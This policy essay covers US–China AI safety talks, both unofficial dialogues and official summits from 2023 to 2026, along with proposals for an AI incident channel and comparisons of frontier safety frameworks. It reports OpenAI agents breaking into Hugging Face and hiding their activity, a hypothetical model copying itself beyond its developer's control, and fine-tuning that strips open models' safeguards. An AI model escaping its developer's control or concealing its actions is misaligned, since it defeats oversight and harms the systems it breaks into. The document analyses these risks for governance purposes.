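Guest and colleagues published their guide to running such meetings on the same day as the Ditchley statement. They hoped that the meetings would help participants understand the risks and make better decisions at home, and would eventually help lead to a treaty or a global regulator. Their evidence came mainly from handbooks on conflict resolution and three precedents, including Pugwash and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. They admitted that they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. One of them, Fynn Heide, signed the Ditchley statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series.

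Guest and colleagues recommended non-partisan funding, a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland, and participants from other countries so that the meeting would look less like a contest between two countries. Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. They should also know how little influence some of the others had, or they would feel betrayed when someone's employer did the opposite of what that person had recommended. Guest and colleagues also suggested publishing a summary. Each side may neglect safety because it assumes the other will, and a joint statement at least shows that experts on both sides are worried.

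In theory, unofficial meetings influence policy by building trust among participants, which lets them speak frankly and develop shared concepts. Participants then take those concepts home to officials, who change policy. Showing that a meeting had this effect requires evidence for each step.

There is decent evidence that participants come back, which may be a sign of trust. Ten of the 19 Ditchley signatories, including all four from Chinese institutions, also signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue survived the pandemic and the suspension of high-level military contacts in 2022. But people who already agreed would come back too. It would be better evidence if a participant admitted something awkward about their own side, though outsiders would rarely hear about it. The theory that meetings build trust would be weaker if they stopped whenever the governments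 quarrelled, and there is some sign of this. The Chinese organisers Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions "progressed haltingly" from 2019 to 2024 because of growing strategic differences.

The dialogue may not require trust between governments. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI for biological or cyber attacks, which may be why the London signatories chose that subject.

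There is more evidence that concepts have spread, though not that the meetings spread them. Concordia AI recommended the Beijing red lines as a model around the time of the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a survey by the American research institute MIRI, reports that China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity has since named self-improvement, disobedience and deception as risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, two of whose scientists signed the Venice statement, developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, notes that Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. This similarity is some evidence that Chinese and Western researchers share concepts as well as terms. However, Chinese researchers could also have learned these concepts from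 published papers, and the organisers may have invited the laboratory because it was already interested.

IDAIS participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers reported that those in Beijing were enthusiastic. Expressing enthusiasm does not commit officials to act, however, and none of the five meetings took place in the United States.

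Other groups have tried to reach both governments. Experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the first official talks on AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In April 2026 three Americans, two of them former national security officials, went to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they presented a method for spotting early warning signs, adapted from intelligence work, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. While they were still in China, a newspaper confirmed that AI was already on the agenda for the presidents' summit in May, so their trip cannot be credited with putting it there.

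The link between these meetings and policy is the weakest. The best example is the principle that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on it by April 2024, and Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists this among the dialogue's contributions. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) by Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser. The order of events is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the two governments. However, Zeng Yi had argued for the same principle at the Security Council in July 2023, and neither government wanted to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have helped mainly by showing each side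 that the other would accept such a statement.

In a second case, experts with international connections created a Chinese body, CnAISDA, to take part in global discussions of frontier risks. The Carnegie Endowment believes some of them are genuinely concerned about catastrophe. It dates the body's origins to after the Bletchley summit and the founding of the British and American safety institutes, so official events probably mattered at least as much as private ones.

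*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the governments proposed in September 2026 to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal also resembles what unofficial participants had suggested, but officials had a more pressing reason for it, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer.

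The meetings seem to have had a modest effect, though a participant's notes or an official's memoir could settle how much they contributed. The ideas that the two governments have taken up require little of them. They have not agreed to register models, audit each other's regulators or shut down systems that cross a red line, although scientists from both countries have recommended all three.

### Objections to unofficial talks

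Edelman argues that these meetings are useful because nobody at them can promise anything. Governments have "total deniability", so participants can explore an idea that would be embarrassing as an official offer. He added that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. This is a good defence of using unofficial talks to prepare proposals, but a signature at Ditchley or Beijing does not show what either government will do.

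The participants are also unrepresentative. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to choose people who wanted to cooperate on safety, which makes meetings more productive but also explains some of the "remarkable agreement" that Ord found. A sceptic could object that the agreement only shows that scientists who already feared AI share that fear. The organisers have partly dealt with this by inviting people who build the systems. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, before Bowman signed in Venice. Company scientists have more to lose from strict rules than professors do, so their signatures are better evidence, although their employers did not sign.

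The Chinese state can watch Chinese participants and influence what they say, so an American cannot easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an approved one. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of AI, whose chairman signed the Ditchley statement, as a quasi-government organisation. The Chinese team in the Brookings dialogue includes two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

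But an approved opinion can be more useful. If Beijing lets prominent scientists sign a warning about human extinction, it at least does not regard the subject as forbidden. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* took the presence of Chinese officials at the 2024 meeting as a sign of tacit support. However, a government can also use friendly scientists to look cooperative while conceding nothing. One test is whether Chinese participants ever endorse something that would constrain China. The Beijing red lines would do so, as would the London request to delay the release of dangerous open-weight models, since Chinese companies are known for publishing open-weight models.

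Western participants also take risks. Guest and colleagues warned that critics might accuse them of helping an adversary, and that officials might resent private citizens for meddling in foreign policy. Someone could also give away a useful technique for building stronger models. *Topics for Track IIs*, from Guest's institute, IAPS, adds that participants might reveal how far their country's offensive capabilities have advanced. Organisers can reduce the risk of disclosure by keeping the discussion conceptual, but participants may then be unable to settle how to test for a red line, because the most informative tests for weapons or cyber abilities contain technical details they have agreed not to share.

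## Official talks between Washington and Beijing

Only governments could accept any red lines that scientists recommended. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Three years later, their governments had announced only two rounds, one in Geneva in 2024 and one in New York in 2026.

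### Woodside, November 2023

The two governments described the agreement differently. According to the White House, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through government talks. China's foreign ministry listed an AI dialogue among the channels the presidents would open or restore, along with a working group on illegal drugs and calls between military commanders. Washington wanted a meeting about safety, but Beijing's wording left room to discuss anything related to AI, including chips.

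A few days earlier the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, had reported that Biden and Xi would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government mentioned such a pledge in its account of the summit or explained its absence. A ban on AI in drones was always unlikely because it would have ended Replicator, a programme the Pentagon had announced in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

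The nuclear part required much less, because the United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and nobody had suggested that China wanted anything else. The obstacle was probably Beijing's reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces at all. China had several hundred warheads and the United States several thousand, and Chinese officials have long argued that the country with the larger arsenal should make the first concessions.

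### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included people from the science ministry and the internet regulator, but the choice of leader suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

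American officials said beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over technology restrictions. At the meeting, they explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments called the exchange constructive but issued no joint statement.

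So each side spent part of the only meeting on a subject that the other would not negotiate. This is common in a first round, and the officials may have learned from hearing how the other government ranked the risks, but they needed a second round to use what they learned.

When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August, the Chinese foreign ministry still listed a second round of talks among the next steps. It never took place under Biden, and neither government gave a reason. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, which shows that a dispute over another issue could stop a specialised dialogue. By autumn the American election was near, and Beijing had little reason to pursue talks with officials who might soon leave.

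### Lima and the nuclear decision

Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. This time both governments published the same commitment, that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also wanted military AI to be developed prudently and responsibly, but did not say what that would rule out.

The sentence on nuclear weapons restored half of the pledge rumoured for the Woodside summit. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which very few people can make. It does not cover the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the software that interprets their signals, any program that ranks a leader's options, or any non-nuclear weapon.

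Those omissions matter because a machine can influence a decision without making it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If an AI system had done his job and passed the warning upwards as 95% certain, a leader with perhaps ten minutes to respond would still have made the decision personally, and the government would have met the terms of the Lima commitment. That commitment is narrower than the United States' own 2022 policy, which requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

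No one can check whether the commitment is being kept. Inspectors would have to examine the software in each country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets, and technicians could change the code after the inspectors left. Even full access would not show whether an officer thinks about a machine's advice or simply approves it.

This is less damaging than it would be for a limit on training compute, because neither government has much to gain by cheating. A president who handed the decision to a machine would give up his own power. The exception is a country that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that situation, and China, with its smaller arsenal, has more reason than the United States to worry about such an attack.

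### Beijing, New York and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term on 30 October 2025, at an air base in Busan, South Korea. Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation, according to China's foreign ministry, but the two governments announced no talks on it.

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Some reports said the two presidents signed an AI safety pact there, but those reports lack official support. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Lim and Kok write that the idea was not formalised at the time.

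Four months passed before officials met. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones. China called the accusation groundless, and the talks went ahead. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic negotiations, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in two months. He said he had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

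The New York session was part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry listed it after tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Diplomats and technology advisers had led the Geneva talks, while the officials in charge in New York spent most of their time on tariffs.

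Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On 24 September, as the leaders met, Trump wrote that super intelligence, his administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China's position was the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi's public position differed somewhat, as he urged AI safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

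Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), has the same two items but uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

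The difference in names is harmless as long as everyone knows that the Americans mean AI in general. It would be riskier in the rules for an emergency line, because an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report an accident with an ordinary model.

The governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They would still need to tell officers in advance whether to use the military line or the AI one if, for example, a military drone's software failed and it flew at a Chinese ship.

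Trump's support for AI talks with China was uncertain. On 28 September, China called dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). The next day, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

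Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to compare ways of keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics were more specific than any the governments had announced after Geneva. But Bessent had told reporters in September that the dialogue was established, whereas in November he said the countries were still establishing it, according to *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026).

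### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In a speech the same day, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he conceded that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Afterwards the American side reported two agreements with Xi.

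Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the guardrails cannot restrain either country. Trump's statement does not strictly contradict his speech, because two countries could agree on guardrails without accepting global rules.

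Bessent reported the second the following day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement would be a much larger commitment than the one made in Lima, since it would cover conventional as well as nuclear weapons.

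How much larger depends on which of his statements one uses. He first referred to "any military decisions that SI makes", then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally said no major operation should be launched without human involvement. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to react. If those guns counted as AI, both navies would already be breaking the first version. The last version would let thousands of drones choose their own targets if a commander had ordered the operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

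The published Chinese account contains neither agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In this account, he did not mention guardrails or military decisions. The phrase about human control comes from his 2023 initiative, and Wu Zhaohui had used it at Bletchley. Bessent may have mistaken a standard Chinese formula for a new promise about weapons. Alternatively, the leaders may have discussed weapons and Beijing may have left this out, since Chinese summaries of such meetings are often brief.

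That day, Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It was an obvious opportunity to write the principle down, but the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

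In Lima, both governments published the commitment in nearly identical words. Beijing has not yet done the same for the two Shenzhen agreements, so the evidence for them is the American account of the conversation.

The next round of the AI dialogue was also due in November. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) appeared in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, with a caption that still gave November as the date for the round. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the round, but neither would be the working session on testing that Bessent had described.

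| Date | Meeting | Result on AI | Confirmed by both governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, Woodside | Agreement to hold government talks | Yes |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views, no joint statement | Yes |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan | No talks announced | – |
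| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a dialogue | China confirmed it; reports of a signed pact lack official support |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He, New York | First AI session within the trade talks | Yes |
| 24–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, under different names |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in military decisions | No, only American officials reported them |
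| November 2026 | Next round of the dialogue | Not announced by 5 December | – |

### What an incident channel has to settle

The most practical thing the two governments have agreed on is an incident channel, a line for one government to quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He thought it would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The governments have not published any of these.

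Washington and Beijing have not said what counts as an incident. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. In November he described a line for either government to alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two descriptions would lead to alerts in different cases. If an American model copied itself onto other computers inside its developer's own network, that would be a serious incident, but Washington could reasonably decide that it threatened nobody in China.

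With a low threshold, important warnings would get lost among trivial ones, but a high one would give officials an excuse to stay silent. They would often want that excuse, because each report would reveal to a rival what their country's models can do and where its security failed. A sensible compromise would require a call whenever a model has acted outside its developer's control and has reached, or could reach, computers in the other country. Ordinary police and cybersecurity contacts would handle attacks in which criminals deliberately use a model, unless the attack could be mistaken for a government's.

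The official making the call will often know less than the company involved, so the channel can work no faster than companies report to their own governments. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubted that the governments would use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok identify the absence of private companies as a gap. California's law on frontier models, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Those reports go to the state's emergency office, not to the Treasury.

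### If the victim had been Chinese

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. A good test is to imagine that they had instead broken into ModelScope, a similar platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba.

ModelScope's engineers would see hundreds of attackers working together from American servers and trying to hide their activity, and would have good reason to suspect an American intelligence agency. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, companies must report serious cyber incidents to the authorities within hours. Beijing might therefore know about the attack days before anyone in Washington did, and would probably send the first message on the channel, to ask about the attack, before Washington could send a warning.

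The American duty officer would then ask the intelligence agencies, which would truthfully answer that they were not involved in the attack. If the officer passed this on and the attack continued, Beijing would think the denial was a lie. An honest answer given before checking with the companies could therefore do more harm than no answer. The officer needs contacts at every major developer who can be reached at any hour, and a standard first reply saying that the United States has received the question, is checking with its companies, and will report back at a stated time.

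Once OpenAI had found the cause, Washington could tell Beijing which company was responsible, which servers the agents were using and when the company would shut them down. Chinese engineers could check the shutdown time by watching whether the attack ended then. That would show that the Americans could stop the agents, but not that the attack had begun by accident, because an intelligence agency can also stop an operation when it chooses.

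Proving the accident would be harder. OpenAI's internal records would be the best evidence, but they would also reveal much about its models and security. METR investigated the real incident, and a similar group could examine the records for both governments, though Beijing might not trust an American one. The governments would need to choose investigators before an incident, since they are unlikely to agree on any during one.

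Washington would also have to decide whether to reveal how the agents got in. If they had used an unknown flaw in common software, ModelScope would need the details to protect itself, but an intelligence agency that wanted to keep the flaw for its own use would object. The channel's rules should at least require the caller to give the victim enough information to stop the damage.

None of this would guarantee a calm response, and a government could abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as a runaway experiment. But Beijing would have to decide how to respond either way, and it would decide better with a company's name and a shutdown time than with only a list of American addresses.

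### The hotline of 1963 and the calls nobody answered

Berkowitz reported that some commentators compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August as a pair of teletype machines, not a telephone. Written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than a conversation through interpreters, and they gave leaders time to think. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to check that the link still worked.

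The closest precedent for an AI channel is the use of the Washington–Moscow hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. Soviet commanders could see the aircraft but not tell what they were for, just as ModelScope's engineers could see the agents but not tell who had sent them.

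A less famous agreement, made between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is a better model for the rules. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the country that owned the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless. In a few lines, the agreement set out which incidents counted, who had to give notice, how quickly, and what had to happen next. An AI version would be more difficult to write because a runaway agent is harder to recognise than a missing warhead, but the governments could copy the 1971 agreement's structure.

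China and the United States have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but US officials have repeatedly struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in crises. Lim and Kok recall that this happened in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan, and the American ambassador waited hours for anyone in Beijing to return his calls. China's defence minister declined a call after the balloon incident of February 2023. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

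Chinese officials may refuse American hotline calls for at least two reasons. They often cannot speak to a foreign government in a crisis until the leadership has agreed on a position. Some Chinese strategists also argue that hotlines encourage American risk-taking near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. On that view, refusing a call makes the United States more careful.

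The second explanation applies less to AI accidents, because no one would send 700 agents into a rival's computers expecting a hotline to resolve the incident. The first is more worrying, because China regarded itself as the injured party in all three crises and would have done so in the ModelScope case too. China's record of answering is therefore worst in the kind of incident where Washington would most need an answer.

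Engineers, rather than politicians, could handle the first exchange. If a short technical message needed no approval from the leadership, a Chinese duty officer could confirm receipt and pass on server addresses while senior officials were still deciding what to say. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on a similar arrangement for cybercrime, with timely answers to requests for information and a hotline for requests that stalled. The cyber talks lapsed after 2017, so any new line would need regular practice to keep working when relations are poor. A monthly test with an invented incident would take little effort, and a missed test would alert both governments to a problem before a real emergency.

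### Narrow talks or a wider bargain

The governments also have to decide whether AI safety belongs in the trade talks. Bessent's November speech grouped the AI dialogue with the two new boards on trade and investment (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). One advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He Lifeng have their presidents' attention and meet often, whereas the Geneva delegations met once and had no deadline for meeting again. Another is that a country that wants lower tariffs has a reason to keep attending.

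The disadvantage of the present arrangement is that a trade dispute can interrupt work on safety. The Commerce Department tightened the chip export controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the November round does not seem to have been announced since. The timing is not evidence that the tighter controls caused the lack of an announcement, but nothing in the arrangement would prevent that. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

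A wider bargain also gives each side a reason to treat safety measures as concessions. China has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its own export control list, according to EconoTimes, so both governments now have restrictions they could offer to relax. Such bargaining might produce a useful deal on chips, but it would be a bad way to run an incident channel. The value of a warning about runaway agents does not depend on tariffs for either country, and a government that sees warnings as favours may withhold one.

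A narrow agenda is not enough to keep chips out of the talks. In Geneva, the Americans tried to exclude the subject, but the Chinese delegation raised it anyway. It would be more realistic to let trade negotiators argue about chips and give a separate group of technical officials a standing instruction to keep meeting regardless. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a group, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials privately discussed compliance with their missile treaties. It kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much of the two governments' other business had stopped.

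A technical group could start with the incident rules and then compare how each country tests models before release. Abiri proposes a related subject: what developers must do before they release a system. That subject suits China, whose regulators already require some tests, better than it suits an American administration that resists new rules for its companies. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expected the two sides to discuss more sensitive subjects, such as AI weapons and the alleged copying of American models, once they trust each other more. Leaving the copying dispute for later is sensible, because it concerns commercial theft as much as safety and could easily take up every meeting.

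The group would need people whose job is to test models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Chinese institutions behind CnAISDA have many of them, but the Treasury and China's commerce ministry do not. Trump and Xi could put such people in charge when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they will also have to use that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce.

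## What cooperation on frontier models has consisted of

Besides holding talks, people in China and the United States have worked on the safety of AI models, sometimes together but more often in parallel. The table ranks possible forms of cooperation roughly by how much each side must reveal or give up.

| Step | What it involves | How far the two countries had got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
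| Exchanging views | Each side explains what it thinks and does | Often, in official and unofficial talks |
| Publishing together | People from both countries sign the same research | Often |
| Adopting similar rules separately | Each side writes its own rules and owes the other nothing | Partly, mostly through companies and laboratories |
| Sharing test methods | Testers on one side can repeat the other side's tests | Only methods that someone has published |
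| Testing models jointly | Testers examine the same model to an agreed plan | Academics have done it; no public record of governments doing so |
| Sharing incident data | One side tells the other what went wrong with a model | A channel agreed, but no known use of it |
| Accepting limits | Each side gives something up because the other does | Only on the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The steps need not happen in this order, since two countries can adopt similar rules without speaking to each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where the parties pursue a common goal in parallel, from collaboration, where they work jointly. Most of the progress on rules since 2023 has been coordination.

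### Papers and a research agenda

Researchers in the United States and China write more papers together than researchers in any other two countries. In AI safety, according to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead. But most American safety papers have no foreign author. The count excludes 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it does not cover most of the work on frontier models.

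In a 2023 paper, Chinese and American researchers jointly tested open models from both countries. The researchers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, took models including Meta's Llama 2 and China's InternLM and Baichuan 2 and trained each a little further on 100 harmful examples. Concordia AI reported that an hour on a single chip was enough to make the models produce harmful content while remaining useful for ordinary tasks. The researchers needed no government's permission because anyone could download the models.

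China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* contrasts joint research on AI governance with cooperation on climate, which shrank when Trump withdrew presidential support in his first term. The AI research has continued in his second term because private foundations can fund it and universities can host it.

The largest joint text is the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the meeting that led to it, on 26 April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the drafters combined existing lists, most of them from Western companies, institutes and academics, and revised the result after several rounds of comments. So the Chinese participants were partly endorsing an agenda that others had begun.

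A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They also include the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but not the American one.

The contributors' new priorities include having developers of open-weight models deliberately retrain them to be harmful before release, to find out what a criminal could do with them. Another is shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI. A companion report on agents comes close to sharing methods, because it collects safety practices from leading developers, such as giving an agent only the access it needs.

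Bengio and colleagues argue that agreeing on research priorities serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That is probably why rival companies signed, but it also means that signing commits them to very little. The contributors acknowledge that developers could have used existing methods to prevent many recent incidents, and that better research will not help much unless companies have stronger reasons to use it.

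### What companies have promised

Zhipu AI was the only Chinese developer among the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish, by the Paris summit the following February, how they would manage severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

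METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. IBM, Mistral and Samsung had also signed in Seoul and were missing from the count, so the gap was not limited to Chinese companies. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, published a framework with Concordia AI in November 2026, 21 months after the deadline. The framework gives guidance to developers of open-weight models in general and does not say that Z.AI will follow it.

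In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of voluntary safety commitments released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a newer version, under which signatories should "strengthen the assessment of risks" from the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". This may refer to catastrophic misuse, but a company could satisfy the wording without setting any threshold or ever holding back a model.

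### One risk under two frameworks

The most detailed Chinese counterpart to Western safety policies is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone need only ordinary precautions, those that cross a yellow line need stronger safeguards, and those that cross a red line may face restrictions on release or further development. Some of this thinking came directly from American practice. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper by the laboratory's researchers, presents yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's.

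The two approaches to biological weapons are similar but define the limit differently. The Chinese framework has a red line for "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Western companies have largely agreed on a threshold of their own. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, defines it as the point at which a model significantly helps non-experts create biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

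Both definitions concern making a difficult crime easier, but the Western one compares the model with whatever else the person could use, such as a search engine. The quoted Chinese wording has no such comparison, so on a strict reading a good textbook also lowers barriers.

The Chinese framework prescribes two sets of questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which cover hazardous knowledge and practical research skills. An examiner can run both in a day. A high score shows that the model knows a lot of biology, but not how much a beginner would gain from using it. Measuring that gain requires a trial comparing beginners with and without the model, which may take months. Western companies also use question sets, usually as a first screen.

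The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. The Chinese framework calls for roughly the same response at a yellow line. If the two governments promised to respect "the biological threshold", they might disagree about whether a model that reached it should be delayed or released with a better filter.

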